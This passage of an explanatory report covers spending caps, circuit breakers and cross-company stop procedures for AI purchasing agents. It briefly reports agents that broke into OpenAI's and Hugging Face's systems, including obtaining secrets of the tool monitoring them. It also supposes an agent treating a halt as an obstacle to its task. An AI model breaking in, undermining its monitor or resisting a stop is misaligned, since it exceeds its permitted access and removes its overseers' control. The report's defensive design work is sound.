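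The safe version also refused a call that the budget could have covered. It reserved 31 units for each call, so only one agent could go ahead, although two calls would have cost 46 in total. This is hard to avoid with model fees, because the length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it. Khan's default estimates set aside four to six times the real cost, and they don't reliably cover models that charge for hidden reasoning. Ye and Tan's system counted tokens after they were used, and in one trial it halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 text tokens only after the agent had used 56,000. Purchases are easier to budget for, since the agent usually has the price before it orders.

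Sometimes the software can't find out whether an action went through. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under fixed permissions, releases the reserved amount only if the action definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum as spent. If the retailer placed an order that the supplier hadn't confirmed, the money for it would stay unavailable until someone checked. This reduces flexibility, but without the rule the agent could spend the same money twice.

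### Budgets that agents pass on

An agent that launches helpers should pay for them out of its own budget. Ye and Tan require that the helpers' shares never add up to more than the parent agent has. They also suggest holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs and returning a helper's unused money to a common pool. If the purchasing agent has $1,000, it might keep $100 and give three helpers $300 each. A helper that spends only $120 returns $180. A helper that launches its own helpers has to fund them from its $300.

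With this rule, the number of agents no longer affects the largest possible loss. A thousand helpers can together spend no more than the original $1,000, whereas without the rule each new helper might receive another $1,000. *Agent libOS* enforces a similar rule by charging every action to the agent that takes it and to all the agents above it. Ye and Tan tested their version on 50 research tasks, each split among three agents, and the shares never exceeded the total. But these budgets covered text tokens and web searches within one system. Between companies, when the retailer's order makes the supplier book a truck, the supplier pays from its own budget.

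### What providers enforce in 2026

Most spending caps from cloud and model providers limit what a customer pays the provider, not what the customer's agents buy. If each order uses five cents' worth of a language model, an agent with a $250 cap on model fees could still place 5,000 orders, worth $250,000 at $50 each.

The caps also work at very different speeds, according to the providers' documentation. The table draws on OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google's *Billing*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the AWS Budgets manual and AWS's *Create a payment session*.

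| Service | What it limits | What happens at the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI API** | Monthly model fees for an organisation or project | With a hard limit, requests fail; with an alert, they continue | "Not instantaneous", so small overruns are possible |
| **Google's Gemini API** | Monthly model fees for a project, plus a limit for the whole account | At the account limit, Google pauses all linked projects | Up to about 10 minutes for project caps; agent sessions may run over |
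| **Google Cloud spend caps** | Monthly fees for one service in one project | New requests stop, but those in progress finish | Faster than billing reports, which can take over 24 hours |
| **AWS Budgets** | Cloud costs or usage | AWS sends an alert and can block new resources if the customer sets this up | Updates typically 8–12 hours apart |
| **AWS AgentCore payments** | An agent's payments within one session | AWS denies further payments | Check comes before payment |

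A delayed cap allows the agent to overspend by its rate of spending times the delay. Google introduced project caps in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, 2026). Google holds customers responsible for overruns during the caps' ten-minute delay, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. In the same article, a developer reported that charges had grown by $200 in 20 minutes, even after deleting all the access keys. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost $100. The gap between updates at AWS can be 12 hours, which would cost $7,200. Snowflake offers faster, hourly budget updates, but customers pay for the extra computing power these use, according to its *Cost management* (2025).

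Google Cloud advises setting a cap slightly below the real limit to allow for the delay before the cap takes effect. That works if spending is steady, but when a failure multiplies, spending in the last ten minutes can far exceed all the spending before it. A rate limit limits the size of the overrun. With the retailer's bucket, a purchase cap that took effect ten minutes late would let through at most $3,000 in steady spending, plus up to $1,000 if the bucket was full.

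AgentCore's session budgets come closest to what a purchasing agent needs. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* describes the preview version. When an agent reaches a paid website and receives a request for payment, AgentCore pays from a digital wallet, within a spending limit that developers set before the agent runs. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* reports that the released version also lets an agent agree to a maximum price when the final cost depends on usage. The retailer could reserve that maximum in its own budget.

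The session budget is optional, however, and covers only one session. AWS offers a plug-in that lets an AI programming agent create sessions itself. If the purchasing agent had the same permission, it could open a new session whenever it used up the old one's budget, and the cap would no longer limit its total spending.

Companies should also check periodically that their caps still work as expected. According to OpenAI's settings page in May 2024, OpenAI would reject requests once a project passed its monthly limit (Willison, 2024). A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes different wording, under which the limit only triggered alerts and requests would continue. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer reported that a project had spent $1,800 on a $1,000 cap while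 its status still showed green. Other users replied that OpenAI had removed hard limits a year earlier, which the customer disputed. These posts are unverified, and OpenAI now offers hard limits again. But a customer who set a cap in 2024 and never checked it again could easily have lost its protection without knowing.

### How limits fail

If a retailer's 200 agents each have a $1,000 cap, a faulty stock file that they all read could lead them to spend $200,000 in total. No agent would exceed its own cap, so the warning sign would be many agents using much more of their caps than usual on the same day. A $50,000 cap on the whole group would limit the total. The retailer should keep the individual caps as well, or one faulty agent could use up the $50,000 and leave the other 199 unable to order anything. Some services also let companies cap model fees. Vercel's *AI Gateway Budgets and Spend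 Limits* describes caps for a team, a project or a single access key, so a company could cap each agent's fees by giving it its own key.

Separate caps also add up across companies. The retailer's cap covers its orders, the supplier's covers its truck bookings and the carrier's covers its spending on drivers. With a $10,000 cap at each company, one fault could cost the three of them $30,000. Similarly, if ten suppliers each give the retailer $5,000 of credit, its agent can run up $50,000 in debts. Each company's records look normal, and the excess appears only when someone adds up the invoices. A shared limit would catch it earlier, but the companies would first have to agree on who keeps the count.

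Limits also don't stop a harmful action that fits inside them. A monthly cap of $50,000 allows a single $45,000 order for goods that nobody wants. That order is easy to spot afterwards because it takes up most of the month's budget. A $900 payment to a fraudster who has copied a supplier's invoice is harder to find because it looks like an ordinary payment. The retailer may learn about it only when the real supplier asks to be paid. A lower cap per transaction reduces the largest possible loss from a single action, but sends more legitimate orders to a person for approval.

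A spending cap doesn't stop harmful actions that involve no spending. An agent could send the retailer's confidential price list to 500 suppliers, delete customer records or cancel orders that the shops need. Wrong cancellations even reduce spending, so the budget screen would look unusually good while the shops ran out of stock. The retailer therefore needs separate limits on emails, deletions and cancellations, and has to monitor those counts directly. Choosing a tolerable number for each is harder than choosing an amount of money. Fifty wrong cancellations may be a nuisance, but a single leaked price list may be a disaster, and any email limit above zero could still let that leak happen.

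Finally, people raise limits that get in the way of normal work. Ye and Tan's experiments give some idea of how much less work agents might complete under a limit. They had agents write and check programs for 70 problems, once with up to six rounds of revision and no limit on text tokens, and once with up to three rounds and a limit of 50,000 tokens. The tighter limits cut average token use by 90%, probably in large part by preventing a few runs that would have used very many tokens, since use varied enormously without a token limit. The success rate fell from 60% to 53%. That difference could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. A manager who saw such a drop might well raise the limits.

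A limit's record of changes is the best evidence of whether it still offers protection. If staff have raised the limit three times in a year and never lowered it, or if it now stands at 20 times the busiest normal day, it probably protects very little. When someone manually lifts a Google Cloud spend cap, it doesn't trigger again until the next month unless they also raise the amount, so lifting a cap on the fifth to finish one urgent job could leave the project without one for more than three weeks. It is safer to repeat the loss calculation, then raise the limit to a definite number with an expiry date. If the retailer raised both the capacity and the refill rate of its bucket tenfold for a busy sale, the agent could place 1,100 wrong orders in 15 minutes, at a cost of $55,000, and even a normally quick response would come too late.

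## Setting circuit breakers

The retailer's token bucket would still let a faulty agent place six wrong orders a minute until somebody noticed. A circuit breaker would stop the agent completely. Programmers and stock exchanges have each developed a version, and an agent chain needs parts of both.

### The software breaker

Programmers use circuit breakers to stop a program from repeatedly calling a failing service. The breaker sits between the two and counts failed calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for developers, describes three states, called closed, open and half-open. The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed.

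1. **Closed:** Calls go through as normal. If too many fail within a set period, the breaker opens.
2. **Open:** The breaker rejects every call immediately until a waiting time has passed.
3. **Half-open:** The breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If any of them fails, it opens again and the wait restarts.

By default, the circuit breaker in SmallRye, a software library, opens when half of the last 20 calls have failed, waits five seconds and then allows one trial call. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) suggests separate thresholds for different errors, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections. Microsoft says the wait can increase from seconds to minutes if the service doesn't recover.

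This design would not stop the retailer's doubling chain. The supplier's agent accepts every wrong order, so the breaker would count only successes. Even if someone opened it by hand, the next wrong order would count as a successful trial and close it again.

The retailer still needs a software breaker for when a supplier's system is down. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* gives the example of an ordering service that keeps calling a payment service that has stopped responding. This kind of breaker trips on failed calls, so the retailer has to measure something else to catch orders that succeed but shouldn't.

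### The market breaker

Exchanges have a problem more like the retailer's, because a crash can consist entirely of valid trades. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges began to pause trading in any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Completed trades triggered this rule, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a share. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with "limit up-limit down", which responds to the prices traders offer.

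*"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), an SEC staff paper, describes how the system worked in 2013 and 2014. It averaged a share's trade prices over the previous five minutes and prevented trades outside a band around that average. The band was 5% either side for most large companies and 10% for most others. It was twice as wide at the start and end of the day.

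If the lowest price any seller would accept fell to the bottom of the band, a 15-second "limit state" began, during which shares could trade only at that price. Normal trading resumed if buyers bought all the shares offered at that price or the sellers withdrew them. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declared a five-minute pause on every exchange, and an auction then restarted trading. The same steps applied at the top of the band, with the roles of buyers and sellers reversed.

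A separate rule can halt trading across the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close, according to the SEC. The 7% and 13% falls can each halt trading once a day, for 15 minutes, but not from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

The price bands follow recent trading, so they adjust to a busy day, while the market-wide rule measures from a fixed price. A purchasing agent's orders also vary with the season, so a moving threshold is attractive, and Microsoft notes that software can now adjust thresholds automatically. But a moving threshold can also adjust to faulty orders. If an agent's orders grow by 5% a week, they double in about 14 weeks, though no week looks unusual compared with the one before. A retailer that uses a moving threshold should also set a fixed maximum.

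### Choosing what to measure

| Measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Order frequency** | Loops and duplicate orders | A few very large orders |
| **Spending speed** | Loops and large orders | Wrong cancellations, leaked data |
| **Refusals** | Broken connections, expired permissions, retry loops | Wrong orders that suppliers accept |
| **Price moves** | Agents bidding against each other | Wrong quantities at normal prices |
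| **Repeated messages** | Agents stuck in a conversation | Loops in which the agents change the wording |

The rate of spending is usually the best single measure for a purchasing agent, because it tracks the loss the retailer wants to limit. If all orders cost about the same, counting them works as well and is simpler. Price is a poor trigger on its own, since a real shortage also raises prices, and a shortage may be when the retailer most needs to buy.

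The agent should not supply the measurement that trips the circuit breaker, whatever that measurement is. An agent that misreads deliveries as shipments will mistakenly report that every order was necessary, and a second copy of the same model might misread the file the same way. The agents in Lin and colleagues' budget tests judged their own chances of success poorly, and the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems obtained secrets belonging to the tool that was monitoring them. The retailer should therefore count orders in the software that sends them to suppliers, and the agent should have no password that would let it change the count or the threshold.

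A simple counter can't interpret what it counts, so the retailer can add a language model as another monitor. The model may trip the breaker, as long as it can't prevent the counter from tripping it. With that restriction, the worst result of a model error is a false halt.

### How often halts are false

The 15-second limit state seems to prevent most unnecessary pauses. Moise and Flaherty found that more than 90% of limit states ended within five seconds. In the summer of 2014, only 8.8% of limit states in large companies' shares lasted the full 15 seconds.

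Many of the remaining pauses may also have been unnecessary. After 83% of the pauses in this group in 2013, and 87% in 2014, the price was back within its earlier band a minute after trading resumed. Moise and Flaherty take this as a sign that the cause was a brief shortage of buyers or sellers, not news about the company. It could also mean that the pauses worked, because they gave buyers five minutes to turn up. The data can't show which explanation is right, and the percentages are based on only about two dozen cases, because such pauses happened about once every five or six trading days.

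The retailer would face the same ambiguity if its agent behaved normally after a restart. Staff have to check the orders that triggered a halt to find out whether it was false.

For smaller companies, the new system increased the number of pauses from about one every two days to 29 a day. Some of the bands were narrower than the old 10% limit. Others had an unrealistic midpoint because the share had not yet traded that day, so the system used the opening offers. More than a third of these pauses came in the five minutes after 9:45 a.m., when the bands shrank to their normal width and prices that had been acceptable at 9:44 could trigger a pause.

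The system faced a much harder test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. It halted trading 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, while 80% of such products had none, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. These figures come from an SEC staff research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, highlights the note's finding that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, which means that most halts interrupted a recovery.

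More than half of the halts were repeats in the same securities. Daniel Gray, an SEC official, suggested a reason at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016). NYSE Arca, the main exchange for these funds, restricted how far prices could move in the auction after a pause. Orders that could not trade within those limits very likely went straight into normal trading, which could not absorb them, and another pause followed. A market professional quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought the five-minute pauses were sometimes too short for the underlying shares to settle. Both may be right, since a longer pause would not have helped if the auction still left the same orders unfilled.

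The market-wide breaker did not trip that morning. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the opening pages of the SEC note, gives the likely reason for the difference. Many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, so the index still included their closing prices from the previous Friday. The retailer's breaker should check how old its data is, because it could miss a failure in the same way if its order count came from a report that updates once an hour.

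### Rushing to act before the halt

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a market-wide breaker. With the breaker, volatility rose sharply and trading surged as prices neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data supports the model.

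In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), a breaker's overall effect on investors depends on why they trade. A halt does harm when it stops people from sharing risks sensibly, but it can help when it stops irrational speculation.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an extreme case. Its new breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. It came into force on Monday, 4 January, and first stopped trading at 1:12 that afternoon. When the market reopened, the index fell to the second threshold in seven minutes, during the heaviest trading of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday it took one minute, as DW reported. Excluding the pause, the market was open for 14 minutes that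 day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

The selling had other causes besides the breaker. SHINE's *Share trade halts after 7% plunge* (2016) mentions weak factory data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders. But the gap of only two percentage points between the first and second halts was a bad choice. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next morning. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

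The American market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 9, 12 and 16 March, according to the law firm Sidley, prices rose slightly after the 15-minute halt, then fell again and closed even lower. On 18 March the S&P 500 closed more than 5% down. The halts did not reverse the decline, but the market didn't reach the second threshold on any of the four days. In America that threshold was six percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it would have brought only another 15-minute halt, so sellers had less reason to rush. The comparison can't prove that the wider gap explains the different outcomes, because the two countries also had different investors and different bad news.

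Studies of the four halts give a more favourable picture than the closing prices do. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after reopening, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. A World Federation of Exchanges study, reported by DerivSource, found that selling pressure eased after the halts. The federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers, so its finding carries less weight than an independent one. Overall, the evidence suggests that a halt can bring buyers back, though trading is rough for the first few minutes after the restart.

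AI agents might rush too, but only if they know about the threshold. A purchasing agent that has misread a file doesn't expect to be halted, so it has no reason to hurry. But if its instructions say that ordering stops after $10,000 a day, it might sensibly bring forward next week's orders before it reaches the limit. If a marketplace halts trading when prices rise 10%, every buyer's agent that knows the rule has a reason to buy as the increase approaches 10%.

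The retailer can leave the threshold out of the agent's instructions and error messages. It can also choose a measure that gives the agent no reason to rush its orders. According to *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by a price level. A breaker based on orders per half hour has a similar advantage over one based on a daily total, because rushing orders only trips the breaker sooner.

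### What to halt, and for how long

The retailer's breaker should stop new orders to all suppliers, because an agent blocked from ordering from one may turn to another. It should leave cancellations and stock checks running, since staff will need both to repair the damage.

A breaker for a supplier that is down should be much narrower. Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for several independent providers, because a fault at one can block access to the others. If one supplier's system fails, the retailer has good reason to let its agent buy from others.

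The best argument for halting a market is that it gives people time to think and take in new information. One study that Moise and Flaherty review found that traders cancelled old orders during pauses and entered new ones that reflected current conditions. Another, using Nasdaq data from 1997 and 1998, found that trading was more volatile after five-minute pauses than after longer halts that ended the next morning.

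A circuit breaker that resets on a timer works when a supplier's system is down, because a trial call after the pause shows whether the system has recovered. When a faulty agent is placing wrong orders, the halt should last until a person has found the cause. After a five-minute pause, the agent will probably read the same stock file and place the same orders again.

This makes each false halt more harmful. One that starts at 10 p.m. might last until staff arrive at 8 a.m. If the shops have two days' stock of detergent, ten hours without orders will do little harm, but fresh food may run out. For fresh food, the retailer needs a deadline by which someone has to restart the agent or place the orders by hand.

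### Restarting safely

After a halt for wrong orders, only a person should be able to reset the breaker, because the agent would probably treat the halt as an obstacle to its task. Fowler recommends that operations staff be able to trip and reset breakers. The person deciding on a restart also needs enough time and information to refuse, or people will come to approve restarts out of habit.

The backlog is the main danger. An agent that normally places six orders an hour will be 60 orders behind after a ten-hour halt. If it sends them all at once, it may overwhelm the supplier's system and will almost certainly trip its own breaker again, much as unfilled orders caused repeat halts in August 2015. Microsoft suggests that a breaker can record rejected requests and replay them when the service recovers. That suits a payment that failed because a server was down, but after a purchasing failure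 it would send the wrong orders again.

The retailer should keep the rejected orders as evidence but not send them. The agent can work out what the shops need from a fresh stock count and combine the missed orders for each product into one. It should then send a few of these orders as a trial, similar to a circuit breaker's half-open state. A person has to compare the trial orders with the stock on the shelves, because the supplier's acceptance doesn't show that the orders are correct.

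### A breaker for the retailer

Suppose the purchasing agent normally places six $50 orders an hour, day and night. The breaker counts the orders in the last 30 minutes, normally about three, and halts the agent when the count reaches a threshold k. If the orders arrive independently of one another, the expected number of false halts a year is approximately

52,560 × P(k − 1) × (1 − 3/k).

The agent places 52,560 orders a year. An order trips the breaker if the agent placed exactly k − 1 others in the half hour before it. P(k − 1) is the Poisson probability of that, given an average of three orders per half hour. The last factor avoids counting the same busy period several times.

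The table compares three thresholds. The last column assumes that three normal orders are already in the count when the doubling chain starts.

| Threshold (orders in 30 minutes) | Expected false halts | Wrong orders before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 100 a year | 7 ($350) |
| 12 | About 9 a year | 9 ($450) |
| 15 | About one every 9 years | 12 ($600) |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 prevents nearly all the false halts and costs only $250 more in each real failure, so the retailer should choose 15. If 20 real failures a year tripped the breaker, about five in six halts at the lower threshold would be false, and staff would soon restart the agent without checking for a real failure. At a threshold of 15, the breaker would stop the doubling chain after about 90 seconds. With the token bucket alone, the loss would keep growing until staff responded.

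False halts will be more frequent than the formula predicts, because real orders come in clusters. If the Monday morning restock is 20 orders at once, it will trip the breaker every week instead of once in nine years. The retailer could raise the threshold to 35 for the restock, as exchanges widen their bands at the opening, and should keep it there until half an hour after the last restock order. Otherwise the agent will trip the breaker when the threshold drops, like the shares that paused just after 9:45.

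Promotions and holidays will cause similar clusters. The retailer can find most of them by running last year's orders through the rule, but until then it should plan for several false halts a year. American exchanges proposed in 2022 to analyse every market-wide halt in a report, according to a filing published by the SEC. The retailer could write a page on each halt, recording whether the orders that triggered it were wrong, to learn its actual rate of false halts.

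The restart rule can be short. The person on duty reads the orders that tripped the breaker, writes down the cause, discards the rejected orders and reloads the stock figures. She then approves the agent's next five orders one by one before it runs freely again. If the breaker trips a second time within 24 hours, the agent stays off until an engineer has fixed the fault.

Slower failures can stay below the threshold for a long time. If a fault added six wrong orders an hour, doubling the normal order rate, the breaker would take about two and a half days on average to trip. The agent would reach a daily spending cap of $10,000 first, after about 17 hours.

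As with spending caps, the retailer needs a limit for the whole group of agents as well as for each one. With 20 such agents, a second breaker can count their combined orders, normally 60 in half an hour. Random variation largely averages out across the group, so the formula allows a threshold of 105, less than twice the normal number, with even fewer false halts. But the formula assumes that the agents' orders vary independently, and before a holiday they will all rise together.

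## Making a stop work across several companies

A circuit breaker stops the retailer's own agent but not the actions already under way, and other companies are already working on the orders it has sent. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that if a payment instruction has gone out, staff have to check whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Otherwise they could see no new activity on a dashboard and think the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The trade publisher A-Team Insight notes that cutting off the language model may not stop these actions either.

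### Forty thousand bottles

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 40,000 bottles of detergent for $40,000 at 9:00 a.m. A breaker that counts orders doesn't trip, because this is a single order. A buyer at the retailer spots the order and halts the agent at 9:40. By then the supplier's agent has set the bottles aside and booked two trucks for 11:00, and the retailer's bank is due to send the payment at noon.

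| Company | What it can see | What it can cancel | What it can reverse later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retailer** | Its order, its real stock and the status of its payment | Orders it hasn't sent yet | Very little without the supplier's agreement |
| **Supplier** | The order, the allocated stock and the truck booking, but not the retailer's real stock | The allocation, and the trucks if the carrier's terms allow it | It can take the goods back and refund the money |
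| **Carrier** | The booking and its trucks, but not whether anyone needs the goods | The pickup, until the trucks leave | It can turn the trucks round, but the drivers' time is lost |
| **Retailer's bank** | The payment, but not the goods | The payment, if the retailer asks before it goes out | It can ask for the money back, usually with the supplier's consent |

The details depend on the contracts and the payment method. An instant bank transfer, for example, may be final within seconds.

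Only the retailer knows that the order is wrong, but it needs the supplier to cancel nearly everything, and the supplier has no reason to doubt the order. The retailer should therefore reach someone at the supplier who can act, and ask what else the order has set off. The supplier's agent may already have ordered more detergent from the manufacturer to refill its warehouse, which the retailer's records would not show.

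### Hold first, then cancel

The buyer's first step was to stop the agent from placing more orders. In interim advice published in August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to make sure they can halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting the agents' network access and their connection to the infrastructure that runs the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Withdrawing the agent's access credentials also helps, because it can't place orders without them.

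The retailer should isolate the agent but leave its staff's own access working, because they also use the network to send cancellations. If it shuts down its whole ordering system, staff will have to cancel by phone.

The buyer should then ask the supplier, the carrier and the bank to put everything connected with the order on hold, so that the bottles stay in the warehouse, the trucks wait and the money stays in the account. A short hold does little harm, so she can ask for it before she understands what went wrong and lift it if the order turns out to be right.

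If she can't reach all three at once, she should start with whichever action will become expensive to undo first. She would call the supplier about the 11:00 trucks before the bank about the noon payment. If the payment were due at 10:00, she would call the bank first.

Once everything is on hold, the companies should cancel the order before the bookings and payments that followed from it, because the other agents will keep acting on the order while it stands. If the carrier cancels the trucks first, the supplier's agent may simply book another carrier. If the bank cancels the payment first, the supplier's agent may treat the retailer as a bad debtor and stop deliveries that the shops need. After cancelling the order, the supplier can release the stock and cancel the trucks and any replacement order. The retailer and the supplier can then cancel their payments.

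The retailer still has to correct its own records. If its system lists 40,000 bottles as on their way, the agent won't order detergent after it restarts, and the shelves will gradually empty. Gulf News recommends agreeing before an incident on who can stop the activity and who can approve a restart.

### Permission that runs out

Some agents may keep buying after a stop because they are acting on outdated permission. In Reid and colleagues' example, a purchasing agent closed a server deal above its lowered spending limit. It should have checked the limit again just before committing the money, although the limit could still change in the short time between that check and the supplier's acceptance.

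Permission that expires can limit the damage if a stop signal is late or gets lost. If the agent has to renew its permission every five minutes, and suppliers refuse orders without current permission, the agent stops within five minutes even if the signal never arrives. The retailer's token bucket would let through at most 50 more orders in that time (20 + 6 × 5), worth $2,500.

This makes every order depend on the renewal service. If that service fails, healthy agents stop too, much as AWS lost the use of working servers when it couldn't renew their leases. Making each permission last longer reduces this risk but lets more wrong orders through after a stop.

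### Who would run the shared controls

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes an ambitious design for controls shared between companies. Agents would trade in specially designed markets, separated from the open internet and the real financial system. The design is mainly meant to address the risk that many limited agents working together could reach a general intelligence that none of them has alone.

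One proposal has four layers of defence: market design, the safety of individual agents, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The layers protect well only if they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, if three companies' circuit breakers all rely on the same faulty count, they are little better than one.

Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is meant for a future large network of agents, not today's. Companies still rarely connect their agents deliberately, so they have little experience with shared controls. The table lists the closest existing practice for each control.

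| Control | Who could run it | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearance period** | Two companies under a contract, a marketplace or a payment provider | Card payments, where the bank approves a purchase before the money moves |
| **Compulsory delay** | A marketplace, or one company for its own agents | Short trading pauses on stock exchanges |
| **Monitoring of all agents** | A marketplace or a card network | Exchanges' monitoring of their own trades |
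| **Tiered breakers** | A marketplace | American halts for single shares and for the whole market |
| **Joined logs** | Every company, in an agreed format | Investigators combining records after a failure |
| **Incident contacts** | Every company | On-call staff within one company |

Hardly any of this is available in an open environment, where the companies have agreed on nothing. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, gave businesses the simpler advice to control their own agents and stop outside agents from abusing their systems.

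### Clearance periods and compulsory delays

If a single action can do serious harm, the clearance period has to be longer than the time to stop, but if losses build up, the period only has to cover the difference between the time to stop and the time to harm. Twenty agents that together lose $2,000 a minute reach the retailer's $50,000 limit after 25 minutes, and a slow stop takes 40 minutes. With a 15-minute clearance period, the orders from the first 25 minutes are final by the time staff step in, but the rest can still be cancelled. This reduces the loss from $80,000 to $50,000, and any longer clearance period keeps it below the limit. The chain that doubles every 30 seconds needs a clearance period of more than 35 minutes, because it passes the limit after only four and a half minutes.

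Staff also need to be able to cancel many orders at once. The 20 agents place 40 wrong orders a minute, so a 15-minute period leaves 600 pending. Cancelling them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take one person 100 minutes, and most would become final before she reached them. Putting the whole group on hold should therefore pause the 15-minute period for every order in it.

A clearance period keeps deals reversible, but it may not slow the chain, because the supplier's agent can still book trucks immediately and those bookings can trigger further actions. A compulsory delay slows the chain by making each agent wait before taking the next step. If every step in the doubling chain had to wait an extra five minutes, the loss would pass $50,000 after 49.5 minutes, late enough for the retailer's slow response to come first. An ordinary order that passes through two such steps would also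 take ten minutes longer.

Tomašev and colleagues would go further and have people verify agents' financial transactions and outside messages before they affect real-world systems. That would cover nearly everything a purchasing agent does, and the reviewers would soon approve orders out of habit.

The companies also have to decide what happens if nobody responds. An order normally becomes final at the end of its clearance period, which lets business continue when staff are away but is dangerous if the order is wrong. OpenAI chose the opposite default after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Gulf News, its rule for the most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company's eventual goal is "fully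 autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A marketplace could combine the two defaults by letting ordinary orders clear automatically and holding suspicious ones until a person releases them.

Buyers can abuse a clearance period, though. If cancelling costs nothing, an agent looking for the lowest price could reserve stock from five suppliers, wait an hour and keep only the cheapest order. The other four suppliers would have turned customers away to fill orders that were then cancelled. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it should be low enough that staff don't hesitate to cancel orders placed by mistake.

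### Seeing the whole chain

Some failures are visible only in the combined activity of many companies. Suppose 200 retailers on a marketplace each place an average of three detergent orders every half hour, and a faulty forecast raises that by 20%. No retailer would notice an average of 3.6 orders instead of three. But the marketplace would see about 720 orders instead of 600, when random variation usually moves the total by only about 24. A heatwave or a holiday could cause the same rise, so this signal is a better reason to call a few of the retailers than to halt trading.

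Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the network of exchanges between agents for stable, tightly connected groups, as a sign of new collective abilities. A marketplace could use a similar map to notice that a carrier's confirmations keep leading to new orders from the same retailer. But a marketplace sees only its own trades. A card network such as Mastercard, which can already identify some purchases by agents, sees payments across many shops but not stock or trucks. Companies may also object to giving a marketplace this information, especially if it sells competing products. They could ask the marketplace to publish only totals.

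To trace a mistake, the companies need compatible logs that give each action its own number and record the number of the action that triggered it. The supplier could then find the truck booking and the replacement order within seconds, without showing the retailer its prices. The ordering software, not the agents, should add these numbers.

Incident contacts are much easier to arrange. The NCSC advises companies to make it as easy as possible for others to identify their agents' activity, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. That would have helped Hugging Face, which announced the July break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. The NCSC also recommends naming the people responsible for running agents. An agent card could list an emergency phone number, as long as the person who answers can put orders on hold, even on a Sunday.

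### From one agent to the whole marketplace

A marketplace can respond to a failure in stages. It might first limit the rate of one agent's orders, then halt all of that company's agents, then pause trading in one product, and finally pause everything. The narrowest response that works is usually best, because a wide halt also harms companies that had nothing to do with the failure.

Suppose the marketplace handles 10,000 orders an hour and 50 of them are wrong. Pausing all orders for an hour delays 199 good orders for every wrong one it stops. If all the wrong orders are among that hour's 300 detergent orders, pausing only detergent delays five good orders for every wrong one. The companies waiting for detergent will still be annoyed, but far fewer shops will run short.

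Moving up one stage at a time can be too slow. If wrong orders double every 30 seconds, they can grow about a thousandfold during a five-minute wait to see whether a narrow halt has worked. The marketplace should skip stages when orders are growing very quickly or the failure has already spread to several companies.

The marketplace also has to apply the halt where it accepts orders, not on the servers that run the agents. A-Team Insight points out that a service spread across several cloud regions may reroute traffic around the disabled part, and copies of a model may restart elsewhere. During a general pause, the marketplace should keep accepting cancellations and stop counting down all clearance periods. Otherwise, wrong orders will become final while their buyers are locked out.

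### Why a company might not slow down alone

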